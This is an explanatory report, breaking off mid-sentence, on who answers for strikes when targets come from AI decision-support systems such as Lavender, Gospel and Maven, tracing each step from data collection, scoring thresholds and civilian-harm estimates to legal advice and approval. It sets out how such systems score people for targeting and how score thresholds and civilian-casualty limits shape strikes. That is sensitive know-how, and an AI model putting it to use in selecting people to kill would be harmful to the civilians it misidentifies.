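# Accountability for strike decisions when targets come from a computer-generated list

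## Computer-generated target lists and the commander's place in a strike

Armed forces increasingly use software to help them choose what to attack. The software sorts through intelligence data, such as satellite images, drone video and phone records, and produces a computer-generated target list of people, buildings or other objects. Each entry is a target nomination, a proposal that the military consider striking that person or object. An attack must be allowed by an approving commander, an officer with delegated authority to order or permit a particular strike. If the strike kills the wrong people, someone has to answer for it, and the commander who approved it is the obvious candidate. But the commander did not draw up the list and may not know how the software arrived at it.

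US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and AI tools helped them manage the data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Defense Department officials say they used one such tool, the Maven Smart System, to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. A thousand targets a day is roughly one every minute and a half, which explains why people ask what each approval involved. This rate doesn't measure how long any one officer had to think, since many officers work in parallel and planners can prepare targets long before a war starts.

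Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in a video on 11 March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported in *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Cooper also said that AI tools could cut work that once took hours or even days to seconds. The two statements can both be true, because the seconds are the time the software needs to sift the data and do not include the time a person then spends on each result.

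### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software that produces target lists is a kind of AI decision-support system. It analyses data and gives recommendations to people, who formally make the decision. It differs from an autonomous weapon, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve AI in the use of force. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared them in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

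*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) says decision support can mean describing a situation (flagging the footage that shows a rocket launcher), predicting what comes next (estimating where a unit will move) or recommending an action, such as attacking a particular target. A single system may do all three or only some. The paper traces these systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. Newer systems instead learn patterns from large amounts of data. They are far better at handling large numbers of images and messages, but the rule that put a given person on the list may never have been written down.

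An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. A drone that a pilot steers and fires from a distance is not an autonomous weapon. A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. A commander who approves a strike from a target list knows which target the strike is meant for, but may not know whether that target belongs on the list.

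Blanchard and Bruun divide military targeting into four phases: setting overall goals, finding targets and drawing up lists, carrying out the mission, and assessing the damage. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission. Decision-support software can be used in all four phases, though using it to set overall goals is so far more an aspiration than a practice.

For accountability, the important difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how an error leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person accepts it as true and acts on it. With autonomous weapons, designers and commanders try to limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, or to keep a way of switching the weapon off.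 For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue, the safeguards have to address whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun think that decision-support software can become an autonomous weapon in effect without any change of setting, if operators work so fast, or trust the output so much, that they passively approve whatever appears. They are warning of a risk and do not report that any particular army has let this happen.

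War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that earlier military technology mostly added speed, accuracy or scale after a human had decided what to hit, whereas AI "reaches the verdict itself". That overstates the software's role, because a nomination is not a verdict until someone acts on it. But software that ranks targets does shape the decision before the commander begins to make it, because it determines which targets the commander looks at and in what order.

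Wood and colleagues argue that the danger comes from keeping a human involved, because a computer's recommendation lets people hand over the morally heavy work of deciding who might live or die while still appearing to do it themselves. They suggest that autonomous weapons raise this particular worry less, whatever their other risks.

### Gospel, Lavender and Maven

Three systems come up often in this debate. Gospel, which the Israel Defense Forces have used in Gaza, recommends buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Lavender, also Israeli, ranks people by the estimated likelihood that they are a threat. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir developed for the US government, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts.

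Most of what outsiders know about Israel's Lavender system comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, as Wood and colleagues point out. The American system, Maven, is better documented, but it is used for much more than targeting. According to Terrill, about 5,500 Marines used it in a single month in the summer of 2026, and the Marine Corps now files its routine situation reports through it. Readers can therefore learn little about how a unit picks targets from a statement that it "uses Maven".

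Israel gives much the same assurance as Cooper: a human operator must always approve an attack.

### Authorising and reviewing

That assurance can refer to two different acts. Formal authorisation means that the person with authority permits a strike, regardless of what examination came before it. Substantive review is an examination of the grounds for the strike that could lead the reviewer to reject it. A manager who signs forty expense claims has authorised all forty, but has reviewed only the claims for which they checked the receipts and were prepared to refuse approval.

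Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Blanchard and Bruun have a similar concern about Gospel. According to the reports they draw on, a human still authorises each strike, but the system's design favours rapid recommendations and leaves little to slow the move from recommendation to attack. Richard Moyes, of the British organisation Article 36, has argued that commanders may not know how a computer-generated target list was produced or be able to question it adequately.

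### Three rules that every attack has to meet

Diplomats have spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons but much less time on computer-generated target lists. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular kinds of weapons, gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. They left open whether it would be legally binding, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Software that only recommends targets to people does not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and in a 2025 survey of the field, Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating such software.

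The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every means of warfare, including AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting that law, sets out the basic rules in its *Frequently asked questions*.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. An ordinary building can become a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because those circumstances can change, a list entry that was correct when the software produced it may be wrong by the day of the strike, for example if a warehouse that held rockets in March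 holds flour in June.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Commanders may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. There is no formula for this comparison, so someone has to make a judgement.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must check that the target is what they think it is, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear they were wrong about the target.

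The software might rank a man who lives in a block of flats as a probable member of an armed group. His rank is only an estimate relevant to distinction. It does not show how many neighbours will be home during the strike, how much his death would affect the fighting, or whether waiting until he is alone on a road would spare everyone else. Other software may help with some of these questions, for instance by estimating likely civilian harm. But the lawfulness of the attack depends on all of these factors together, and a high rank cannot make up for missing information about the others.

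States broadly accept that the law allows commanders to rely on automated tools in making these judgements, within limits, but the exact terms remain in dispute, according to Blanchard and Bruun. There is more agreement on who is responsible. The ICRC's view, which states have endorsed in several international forums, is that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines.

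### Four meanings of accountability

The principle that humans remain responsible does not specify which humans are responsible or what their obligations are. People who call for accountability after a strike may want any of four things, and an officer or a government can provide one without the others.

Accountability can mean that an identifiable person made the decision, which is the sense relevant to Cooper's promise about final decisions. The commander is accountable in this sense before anything goes wrong, and equally so if the strike goes well. Formal authorisation is enough to attach a person's name to the decision, but it makes the decision meaningfully theirs only if they had a real chance to say no.

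Accountability can also mean having to explain a strike. After a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data, but the material they released did not independently establish this. They also wanted greater public disclosure of the findings. Their letter demanded an account of what happened but did not yet accuse anyone.

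The approving commander may be unable to account for a strike alone. Part of the explanation may have to come from the analyst who checked the entry, whoever maintained the data, or an engineer at the company that built the software. Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles that researchers first studied in autonomous weapons but that can also arise with decision-support systems. It may be hard to work out why a complex system produced a particular output, and the output may reflect choices that many people made at different times, some years before the war.

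Accountability can also mean being liable to punishment, from a reprimand or dismissal to a criminal trial. Criminal punishment has the strictest requirements, because a court generally needs proof of what the accused did and what they knew or intended. A terrible outcome does not prove either. For example, an officer might carefully check a nominated target against all the available intelligence, then order a strike on a house that turns out to shelter a family. The officer made the decision and has to explain it, but may have committed no crime.

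Lastly, there is repair, which can mean compensation, medical care, rebuilding, or an official acknowledgement of what happened. The state is normally responsible for it, not the officer, and no individual has to be found guilty. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, a warring party that violates the rules is liable to pay compensation if the case demands it. Governments also sometimes pay bereaved families without admitting any violation, as the United States did in Iraq and Afghanistan. A family may receive such a payment without ever learning who approved the strike or why the name or building was on the list.

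## Who decides at each step from data to strike

Armies had a procedure for choosing targets long before software began to propose them. The American version is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which is doctrine, or official guidance that commanders follow unless exceptional circumstances call for something else. It has six phases, which overlap and repeat. The commander sets objectives, staff find and rank targets that would serve them, specialists match weapons to the targets, the commander approves a list and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results. Ekelhof (2018), who attended targeting courses and talked to more than fifty practitioners, reports in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that NATO's cycle is essentially the same. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work, most of it well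 before a commander sees a target.

Suppose an army is fighting an armed group in a city. An electrician there lives on the third floor of a block of flats. He has changed phones three times in a year, and he belongs to a chat group that includes a cousin whom the army knows to be a fighter. Software gives him a score, which puts him on a computer-generated target list. Several more people would have to handle his case before anyone dropped a bomb on him. The best guide to the early steps is what journalists and researchers have learned about Israel's systems, and the best guide to the later ones is US and NATO doctrine. Doctrine describes how the work should be done, which can differ from what a busy headquarters does.

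### From data to a score

Under the doctrine, staff begin with what the commander wants to achieve and then look for things whose loss would help. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats it as fundamental that a potential target matters only so far as it supports enemy capabilities that the commander needs to affect. Scoring software instead starts with a mass of data about a population and picks out the people who resemble known fighters. The electrician could score highly even if his death would make no difference to the fighting.

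Someone first has to decide what data to collect and what to use it for. An Israeli reservist told the London Review of Books that his unit had carried out passive surveillance in Gaza, and that many of the people it watched had nothing to do with Hamas's military operations. When the war began in October 2023, the unit became a targeting unit, and the people it had been watching became possible targets. The reservist also said that mobile networks were down and that people connected to Hamas's military wing had thrown away their phones, which would mean the army had the least new data on the people it most wanted to find.

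Human Rights Watch has given the most detailed public account of how the scoring may work. The account relies on a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool for "finding new terrorists". The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the software data on people whom the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group, and the software looks for characteristics these people share. It then searches for the same characteristics in the rest of the population, which is unlabelled and contains some undiscovered fighters and a great many civilians. Human Rights Watch believes the tool is either Lavender or a system built on the same technology, but could not establish which.

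A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, mentions characteristics that could raise a person's score in a system of this kind, including sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Both apply to the electrician. His family uses the chat group to plan weddings, and he changes phones because he drops them off ladders, but the software can't take this into account unless somebody has recorded it in a form it can use.

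Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, gives a different account of Lavender, in which people write down the attributes of a Hamas member and the software finds everyone who fits. Human Rights Watch's version is better supported because it comes from an officer in charge of such work, while Elliott infers the design from press reports and the Israeli military's short description. The difference matters because an officer who wrote "changes phones often" into a rule can be asked to defend it, whereas a pattern the software learned from examples may have no author. In both versions, people decide what a fighter looks like, either by writing the rule or by choosing the examples. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel has used broad definitions of terrorism and has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. If the examples included people suspected under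 definitions like these, the software would search for more people like them.

Earlier human judgements can also be missing from the data a system learns from. Israel tried out Gospel, its system for recommending buildings and other targets, during the Gaza conflict of May 2021. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, describes a review of that conflict by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States. The review found that the software had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of things that analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had not kept them. The software therefore could not learn from the analysts' decisions about what only looked like a target.

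### The threshold

Someone has to decide how high a score puts a person on the list. According to the reports Human Rights Watch reviewed, Israeli officers set the threshold above which the military can mark a person as a target. If the electrician scores 71 out of 100, lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 puts him on the list even though nothing about him has changed.

Even if the software flags only a small share of civilians, they can make up a large share of the list. Suppose it screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters and 98,000 are civilians. At a certain threshold, it flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. The list then holds 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians, so about 35 per cent of its entries are wrong. The share is this high because civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1 among the people screened.

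Suppose an officer lowers the threshold because commanders want more targets, and the software now flags 95 per cent of the fighters and 3 per cent of the civilians. The list grows to 1,900 fighters and 2,940 civilians, so only 39 per cent of the people on it are fighters. Of the 2,060 names added, 100 are fighters, or about one in twenty. An officer could also raise the threshold, and the table includes a stricter setting. All the error rates in the table are invented for illustration.

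| Threshold | Share of fighters flagged | Share of civilians flagged | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Entries that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 1,400 | 98 | 93% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| Low | 95% | 3% | 1,900 | 2,940 | 39% |

Let p be the share of fighters among the people screened, s the share of fighters that the software flags, and f the share of civilians that it flags. The share of entries on the list that are right is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). This share depends heavily on p, which is a property of the population and not of the software. If 10 per cent of the people screened were fighters, the same software at the middle setting would give a list that was 91 per cent right.

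*Lavender* (Abraham 2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army approved the Lavender system for wide use after checking a sample of its results and finding about 90 per cent correct. The officers said that at one point the system had marked as many as 37,000 men. If the 90 per cent held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly. But the 90 per cent figure applies only to the threshold in force when the army took its sample. Elliott notes the officers' claim that Unit 8200 widened the search parameters in the first weeks of the war, and the reservist who spoke to the London Review of Books said of his own unit that "they lowered their standards". A sample taken before such a change would be weak evidence of how accurate the later names were.

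Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a targeting decision in advance for thousands of people. In the example, moving it from middle to low puts 1,960 more civilians at risk before any commander has looked at an entry. The features used to define a target are another such setting. Academics writing in The Conversation observed that the military can make them as strict or as loose as it likes.

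The officer who sets the threshold may know the list's overall error rates, if anyone has measured them, but knows nothing about the individual people on it. The analyst who later opens a person's file can learn something about him, but may not know how often the list is wrong. A careful reviewer would want both kinds of information, because there is much more reason to doubt an entry on a list that is 39 per cent right than on one that is 93 per cent right.

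### Nomination and the output of the three systems

The electrician's score is above the threshold, so he is nominated as a target. In the American system, each nomination creates an electronic target folder of intelligence, planning and legal information. Once the folder meets certain standards, staff move the entry to a list of candidate targets. Later, the commanders of the air, land, sea or special operations forces nominate validated targets again, this time for attack in a particular period, often a single day.

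A human analyst receives Gospel's recommendation and decides whether to pass it to the forces. Brumfiel reports that Israel's targeting division can send targets to the air force and navy, and to ground commanders through a smartphone app called Pillar of Fire. The inputs probably include phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensors, according to Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel that Gospel can recommend individual fighters as well as rocket launchers and command posts. But Human Rights Watch, drawing on media reports, describes only structures: military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to create a shock and turn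 the population against Hamas.

The best-known output figures come from Aviv Kohavi, the Israeli chief of staff until early 2023. He said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that with the new tools it produced 100 a day and attacked half of them. Mimran gave Brumfiel a lower figure for the new rate, saying that twenty officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, whereas Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. That is 17 to 20 a day, at least fifty times the old rate but well below Kohavi's 100.

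The military's count for May 2021 fits Mimran's account better than Kohavi's. Israel said it struck 1,500 targets in that conflict, and about 200 of them came from Gospel. At Kohavi's rate of 100 targets a day, with half of them attacked, the new tools would have accounted for about 550 strikes over the 11 days of fighting. Kohavi may have been counting everything that Israel's new Targeting Directorate produced, including the work of its hundreds of staff. By mid-December 2023 the military said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in the new war, but Brumfiel could not establish how many of them Gospel had proposed.

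Kohavi's figures, including "half of them attacked", do not show why the other half were not attacked. People may have rejected some of those targets, but a military can also leave a target alone because it has run out of aircraft or because something else matters more that day.

Lavender's place in the chain is in dispute. The Israeli military told the Guardian that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Under the doctrine, that would make its output a set of nominations at most. Abraham's sources describe something that worked more like a finished list. They said the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen a person or to examine the raw intelligence. Elliott thinks both accounts can be largely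 true, with the military describing what it designed and the officers describing how people used it under pressure. This is plausible, and it would mean that calling Lavender a database settles very little, since a database can still function as a target list if officers treat it as one. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue similarly that such systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, although militaries tend to present them as aids.

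Public accounts of Maven's part in targeting are mostly about finding objects in large amounts of imagery. Robert Ashley, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, would not discuss particular tools with Brumfiel but said that such systems often combine several layers of AI, with some finding objects in pictures and others sorting radio transmissions. An object found in a picture is easier to check than a score for a person. If software marks a shape in a satellite photograph as a rocket launcher, an analyst can look at the photograph, but the analyst can't confirm membership in an armed group that way. The photograph may also be old, and it may not show who uses a building now.

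### Vetting and validation

The doctrine then sets out two checks. Vetting is the check on whether the intelligence about a target is correct. Validation is the check on whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders about when it may use force.

In the American version, vetting is optional. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, can ask the intelligence agencies to examine targets that staff are particularly likely to have misidentified, or that may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting everything, because it would overload the agencies and take effort away from the riskiest cases. The agencies' answer is meant to make the uncertainty clear. It does not restrict the commander's authority to attack, and the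 doctrine rules out using it to share responsibility for the risk. Ekelhof, writing about NATO, thinks staff should vet every target before nominating it for attack, because failing to do so could lead to mistaken strikes and violations of the law.

A system that vets only high-risk targets needs a way to identify them. The electrician is a minor figure on a list of thousands, and his score of 71 barely cleared the threshold of 70. That narrow margin is a good reason to look at him more closely, but reviewers can see it only if the score and the threshold stay attached to his name. If his folder lists him only as a "suspected fighter", they can't distinguish him from someone who scored 99.

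A validation board then considers whether he fits the commander's guidance, whether the law and the rules of engagement permit an attack, whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if the military left him alone. For most of these questions, the board takes his identity for granted. According to Ekelhof, validation in NATO's process also covers whether the analysis behind the target is accurate and credible. At this point someone could ask what the chat group was for, but they would need the messages themselves, or an analyst who had read them, to get an answer.

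In the same doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make an entire list ineffective. This makes sense for an air defence network, for example, where sparing one radar may keep the rest working. It makes much less sense for a list of people whom software has scored individually, and a commander who applied the warning there would be too slow to remove a doubtful name.

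### The civilian-harm estimate

Nobody has chosen a weapon yet. Specialists now work out what it would take to kill the electrician and what other damage the weapon would do. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) sets out the American method for estimating that other damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still list the same series of instructions among the materials for the course that trains estimators.

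The analyst works out the area in which the weapon could cause harm and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are any, the analyst tries to reduce the danger. A delayed fuse can make the bomb explode after it has buried itself, an attack from another direction can send most of the fragments away from a neighbouring house, and moving the aimpoint may take that house out of the danger area. If people would still be at risk, the analyst estimates casualties from the number of people normally present, using recent observation or, if there is none, standard population densities.

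The instruction sets out the method's limits. The method assumes that the weapon works and lands as intended. It does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as those walking down the street or driving past. It is not required for tank guns or for most guns and rockets fired directly from aircraft. The estimates go out of date. Analysts must tell commanders about the assumptions and uncertainties behind some of the steps they take to reduce the danger.

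Poor population data would make estimates of civilian harm less accurate. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and appeared to relate to monitoring evacuation and projecting civilian harm. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm exactly how the military used the data, but they resembled those in press descriptions of its evacuation monitoring system. That system also used mobile phones to estimate how many people remained in an area, at a time when Gaza had little electricity for charging them.

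The estimate has another gap that better population data would not close. It counts the electrician's neighbours and family but not the electrician, because he is the target. If he is a civilian, the expected civilian harm is too low by at least one person, and the military advantage it is weighed against is close to zero. A low estimate can therefore make a strike look careful even when the target was misidentified.

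### Legal advice

In the US system, a military lawyer advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement but does not approve the strike. The advice depends on the facts in the folder, such as whether the electrician is a fighter, whom it would be lawful to attack, or a civilian. A good lawyer may ask how anyone knows which he is. Cox, a former US military lawyer who replied to Elliott, recalled taking part in thousands of target reviews and said that raising a concern had several times prevented a mistake that would undoubtedly have killed civilians.

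Cox also wrote that lawyers do not have to review every file, but that doing so is a best practice when there are enough of them. Elliott had tried to estimate whether Israel had enough. The Israeli air force announced that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran thought that the command responsible for Gaza had at most about 50 lawyers, and Elliott guessed that perhaps 10 were on duty for targeting at any one time. If they reviewed every target, each lawyer would have had 17 minutes per target, a pace at which Elliott considers diligent review implausible. However, the number on duty is a guess, and Elliott accepts that lawyers may have reviewed some of the targets before the war. The calculation is a good reason to ask the Israeli military for its records, but it cannot show that nobody read the files.

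Mimran and Gal Dahan, another Israeli academic, say that tools such as Lavender and Gospel are used only at a very preliminary stage. They say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says that these reviewers sometimes reject them. But Mimran also told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure will be more likely to accept what the machine recommends, whether or not it is right.

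### The prioritised list, the approval and the strike

The electrician's entry is now ranked against others for a limited supply of aircraft and bombs. Staff from the different forces combine their nominations into a draft prioritised list and present it to the joint force commander. Ekelhof explains that in NATO this happens at a board that includes legal and political advisers and representatives of the participating nations. The commander can approve a target, reject it or suspend it, for example because the intelligence is too thin. The American list has a cut line, which marks how far down the list the available resources will probably reach. Whether a target falls above or below the line does not depend on any further test.

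By this time, the material on the electrician, months of messages and phone locations, has become a score, the score has become an entry in a folder, and staff have condensed the folder into a brief. Under the doctrine, staff should do this because folders are long and commanders are busy, but mission planners should still have direct access to detailed information about the target and the analysis behind its nomination. With a human nomination, a planner can in principle telephone the analyst and ask. If the analyst accepted a score without opening the messages, the analyst may have nothing to add.

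Software can also help with these later steps. Israel's Fire Factory tool calculates bomb loads, assigns targets to aircraft and proposes a schedule. Mimran and Dahan say it combines the second and third phases, finding targets and matching weapons to them. Elliott considers combining these phases dangerous, because intelligence staff and strike planners are supposed to check each other, and people who want to attack should not be deciding who the targets are. Cox argues that separating the two groups would increase the risk to civilians, since they work best when they sit together. They can both be right about human staff, who can sit in the same room and still challenge each other. Software that joins the two phases would remove a point where one group has to ask the other for something, unless the military deliberately restored it.

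More decisions may follow approval of the prioritised list. The unit that receives the order does its own detailed planning, takes precautions to limit civilian harm, and has to confirm before the strike that the target is still where it should be and still worth attacking. The pilot may be the first person in the chain to see the building live, and can see children playing outside it, but cannot tell why the electrician is on the list.

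### Targets that appear suddenly

All this assumes there is time to plan. US doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, for targets that staff can include in a plan, from dynamic targeting, for targets that they identify too late to include or did not expect. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Staff can plan a strike on a moving target, and a building can become an urgent target when someone walks into it.

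For a dynamic strike, the crew and headquarters go through six steps: find (detect something), fix (establish what and where it is), track (keep watching it), target (choose a response and get it approved), engage (attack) and assess (look at the result). The fourth step includes validation, the check of restrictions and the civilian-harm estimate. The same general standards apply as for a planned strike, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know the target in less detail. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process. Cox adds that people far from an operations centre use an abbreviated harm estimate for dynamic strikes, and that an attack in defence of troops requires no formal estimate.

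For what the doctrine calls on-call targets, staff prepare the action in advance and wait for the target to appear. Strikes on listed people often work this way. Another Israeli tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerts operators when the phone of a person marked as a target enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, the military fed Lavender's results into "Where's Daddy?".

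When a strike relies on phone tracking, one decision settles who the target is, perhaps weeks in advance, and an alert that a phone has arrived somewhere settles where and when to strike. Human Rights Watch warns that phone location is too imprecise to place a particular person in a building, and that people in a war zone often change phones or numbers. The man on the list may have given his old phone to his sister. The civilian-harm estimate also depends on the location, so those on duty tend to have the least time when they must judge who else will die. By then, the target's identity may already look settled to everyone on duty.

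### How far down the authority to approve goes

The commander who approves a strike does not have to be very senior. A joint force commander can delegate validating targets and approving the prioritised list, and usually has to delegate something because one person cannot examine hundreds of strikes a day. Under US doctrine, however, only the joint force commander can designate a target as time-sensitive, meaning important enough to divert aircraft and intelligence to it immediately. The commander accepts a higher risk by doing so. Strikes that exceed certain limits on expected harm go to the defense secretary or the president for a decision.

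For years the United States set one of those limits as a number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Under the 2015 instruction, if estimated civilian casualties exceeded the number set for an operation, the target was classed as sensitive and the strike needed higher approval. Defense Daily reported that the military removed the value from its doctrine in 2018. Under that year's doctrine, a casualty estimate alone does not determine whether a strike is authorised or referred upwards. Critics can argue that commanders will treat a fixed number as an allowance for civilian casualties instead of judging each strike. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended the use of fixed numbers, telling Defense Daily that without one, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

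The rank needed to approve a strike can also change during a war. In the campaign against Islamic State, the head of US Central Command at first had to decide the acceptable risk for any strike that might cause civilian casualties. The coalition later gave that power to the commander of the task force running the campaign, or the commander's deputy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. Delegating the decision brings it closer to people who know the local situation, and means that more officers make it, and more often.

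Israel reportedly allowed strikes to risk many more civilian lives after 7 October 2023. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative marked by Lavender, and that on several occasions it authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that the limit in earlier conflicts had rarely reached 10. It also reported that the military halved the limit for low-ranking militants in November 2023. The Israeli military says its procedures require each target to be assessed individually for military advantage and expected civilian harm.

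An officer sets a limit of this kind once, much like the threshold for the scores, and it then shapes hundreds of decisions by other people. It caps each strike but not the total, so 100 strikes within a limit of 15 could be expected to kill as many as 1,500 civilians without anyone having to approve that figure. Whoever sets the limit takes on a share of the responsibility for every strike it permits, even though somebody else approves each one. An Israeli intelligence veteran told the London Review of Books that sitting in an office and setting the parameters for how many civilians an algorithm may allow to die was "the ultimate abdication of responsibility", though it may be closer to the opposite.

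In this example, the electrician is a planned target of an army that combines a score like Lavender's with the American procedure. The table shows each step from data to strike.

| Step | Who or what decides | What they have to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Intelligence commanders and their staff | Messages, images and phone locations, with gaps where people have gone offline |
| Scoring | Software, using examples that its developers chose | The electrician's recorded habits and contacts, without the reasons for them |
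| Threshold | Intelligence officers | The demand for targets and, at best, overall error rates; nothing about the electrician |
| Nomination | An analyst | His name and score, plus any source material the analyst opens |
| Vetting | The commander decides whether to ask for it; intelligence agencies advise | The target folder and the agencies' own information |
| Validation | A board or an officer with delegated authority | The folder, the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement |
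| Civilian-harm estimate | A trained analyst estimates but does not decide | The place, the weapon, the surrounding buildings and population figures; the analyst takes his identity as given |
| Legal advice | A military lawyer advises but does not decide | The facts in the folder and the harm estimate |
| Prioritised list | Staff draft it; the joint force commander or a delegate approves it | Short briefs, military priorities and the forces available |
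| Approval of the strike | The officer whose authority covers the expected harm | The brief, the estimate, any legal advice and the latest intelligence |
| Execution | The unit commander and the crew | Orders, a location and live images; seldom the data behind the score |

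## The difference between authorising a strike and reviewing it

The officer who approves a strike does not have to examine every target personally. If an analyst has read the target's messages and a lawyer has asked how anyone knows he is a fighter, the commander can spend two minutes on the brief and sign, and the strike has still had a substantive review. The review fails when the analyst passes the name on expecting the commander to check it, and the commander signs assuming the analyst already has. The file then has several valid signatures, but nobody has examined the grounds for the strike.

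To review a nomination properly, a person needs relevant information, enough time, competence, evidence from outside the list, and real freedom to refuse. An approval can be formally valid even if the person who signed it lacked some or all of these, so the signature does not show whether they were able to review the nomination properly.

### What a reviewer needs

The information has to be about the particular nomination, which for the electrician means the messages and contacts that raised his score, how old they are, and how narrowly he passed the threshold. Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the commander or the commander's advisers have to know where the intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it. An officer who sees only "suspected fighter, third floor" has the authority to approve or reject the strike but no basis for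 deciding.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, the legal scholar Rosa Villar argues that software that only displays what an army has gathered leaves people free to judge it for themselves, but software that turns the data into ready-made target profiles removes the context that gives the data meaning. For example, a civilian who joins in the fighting loses legal protection only while doing so, and a profile built from correlations may not show what he was doing or when. Villar concludes that approving such a profile can't amount to a legal assessment. She is right if the profile is all that the reviewer gets, but her conclusion goes too far if the analyst can still open the electrician's chat group and read about the weddings.

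Reading the messages takes time, and so does asking a question and waiting for the answer. The average time available is easy to work out:

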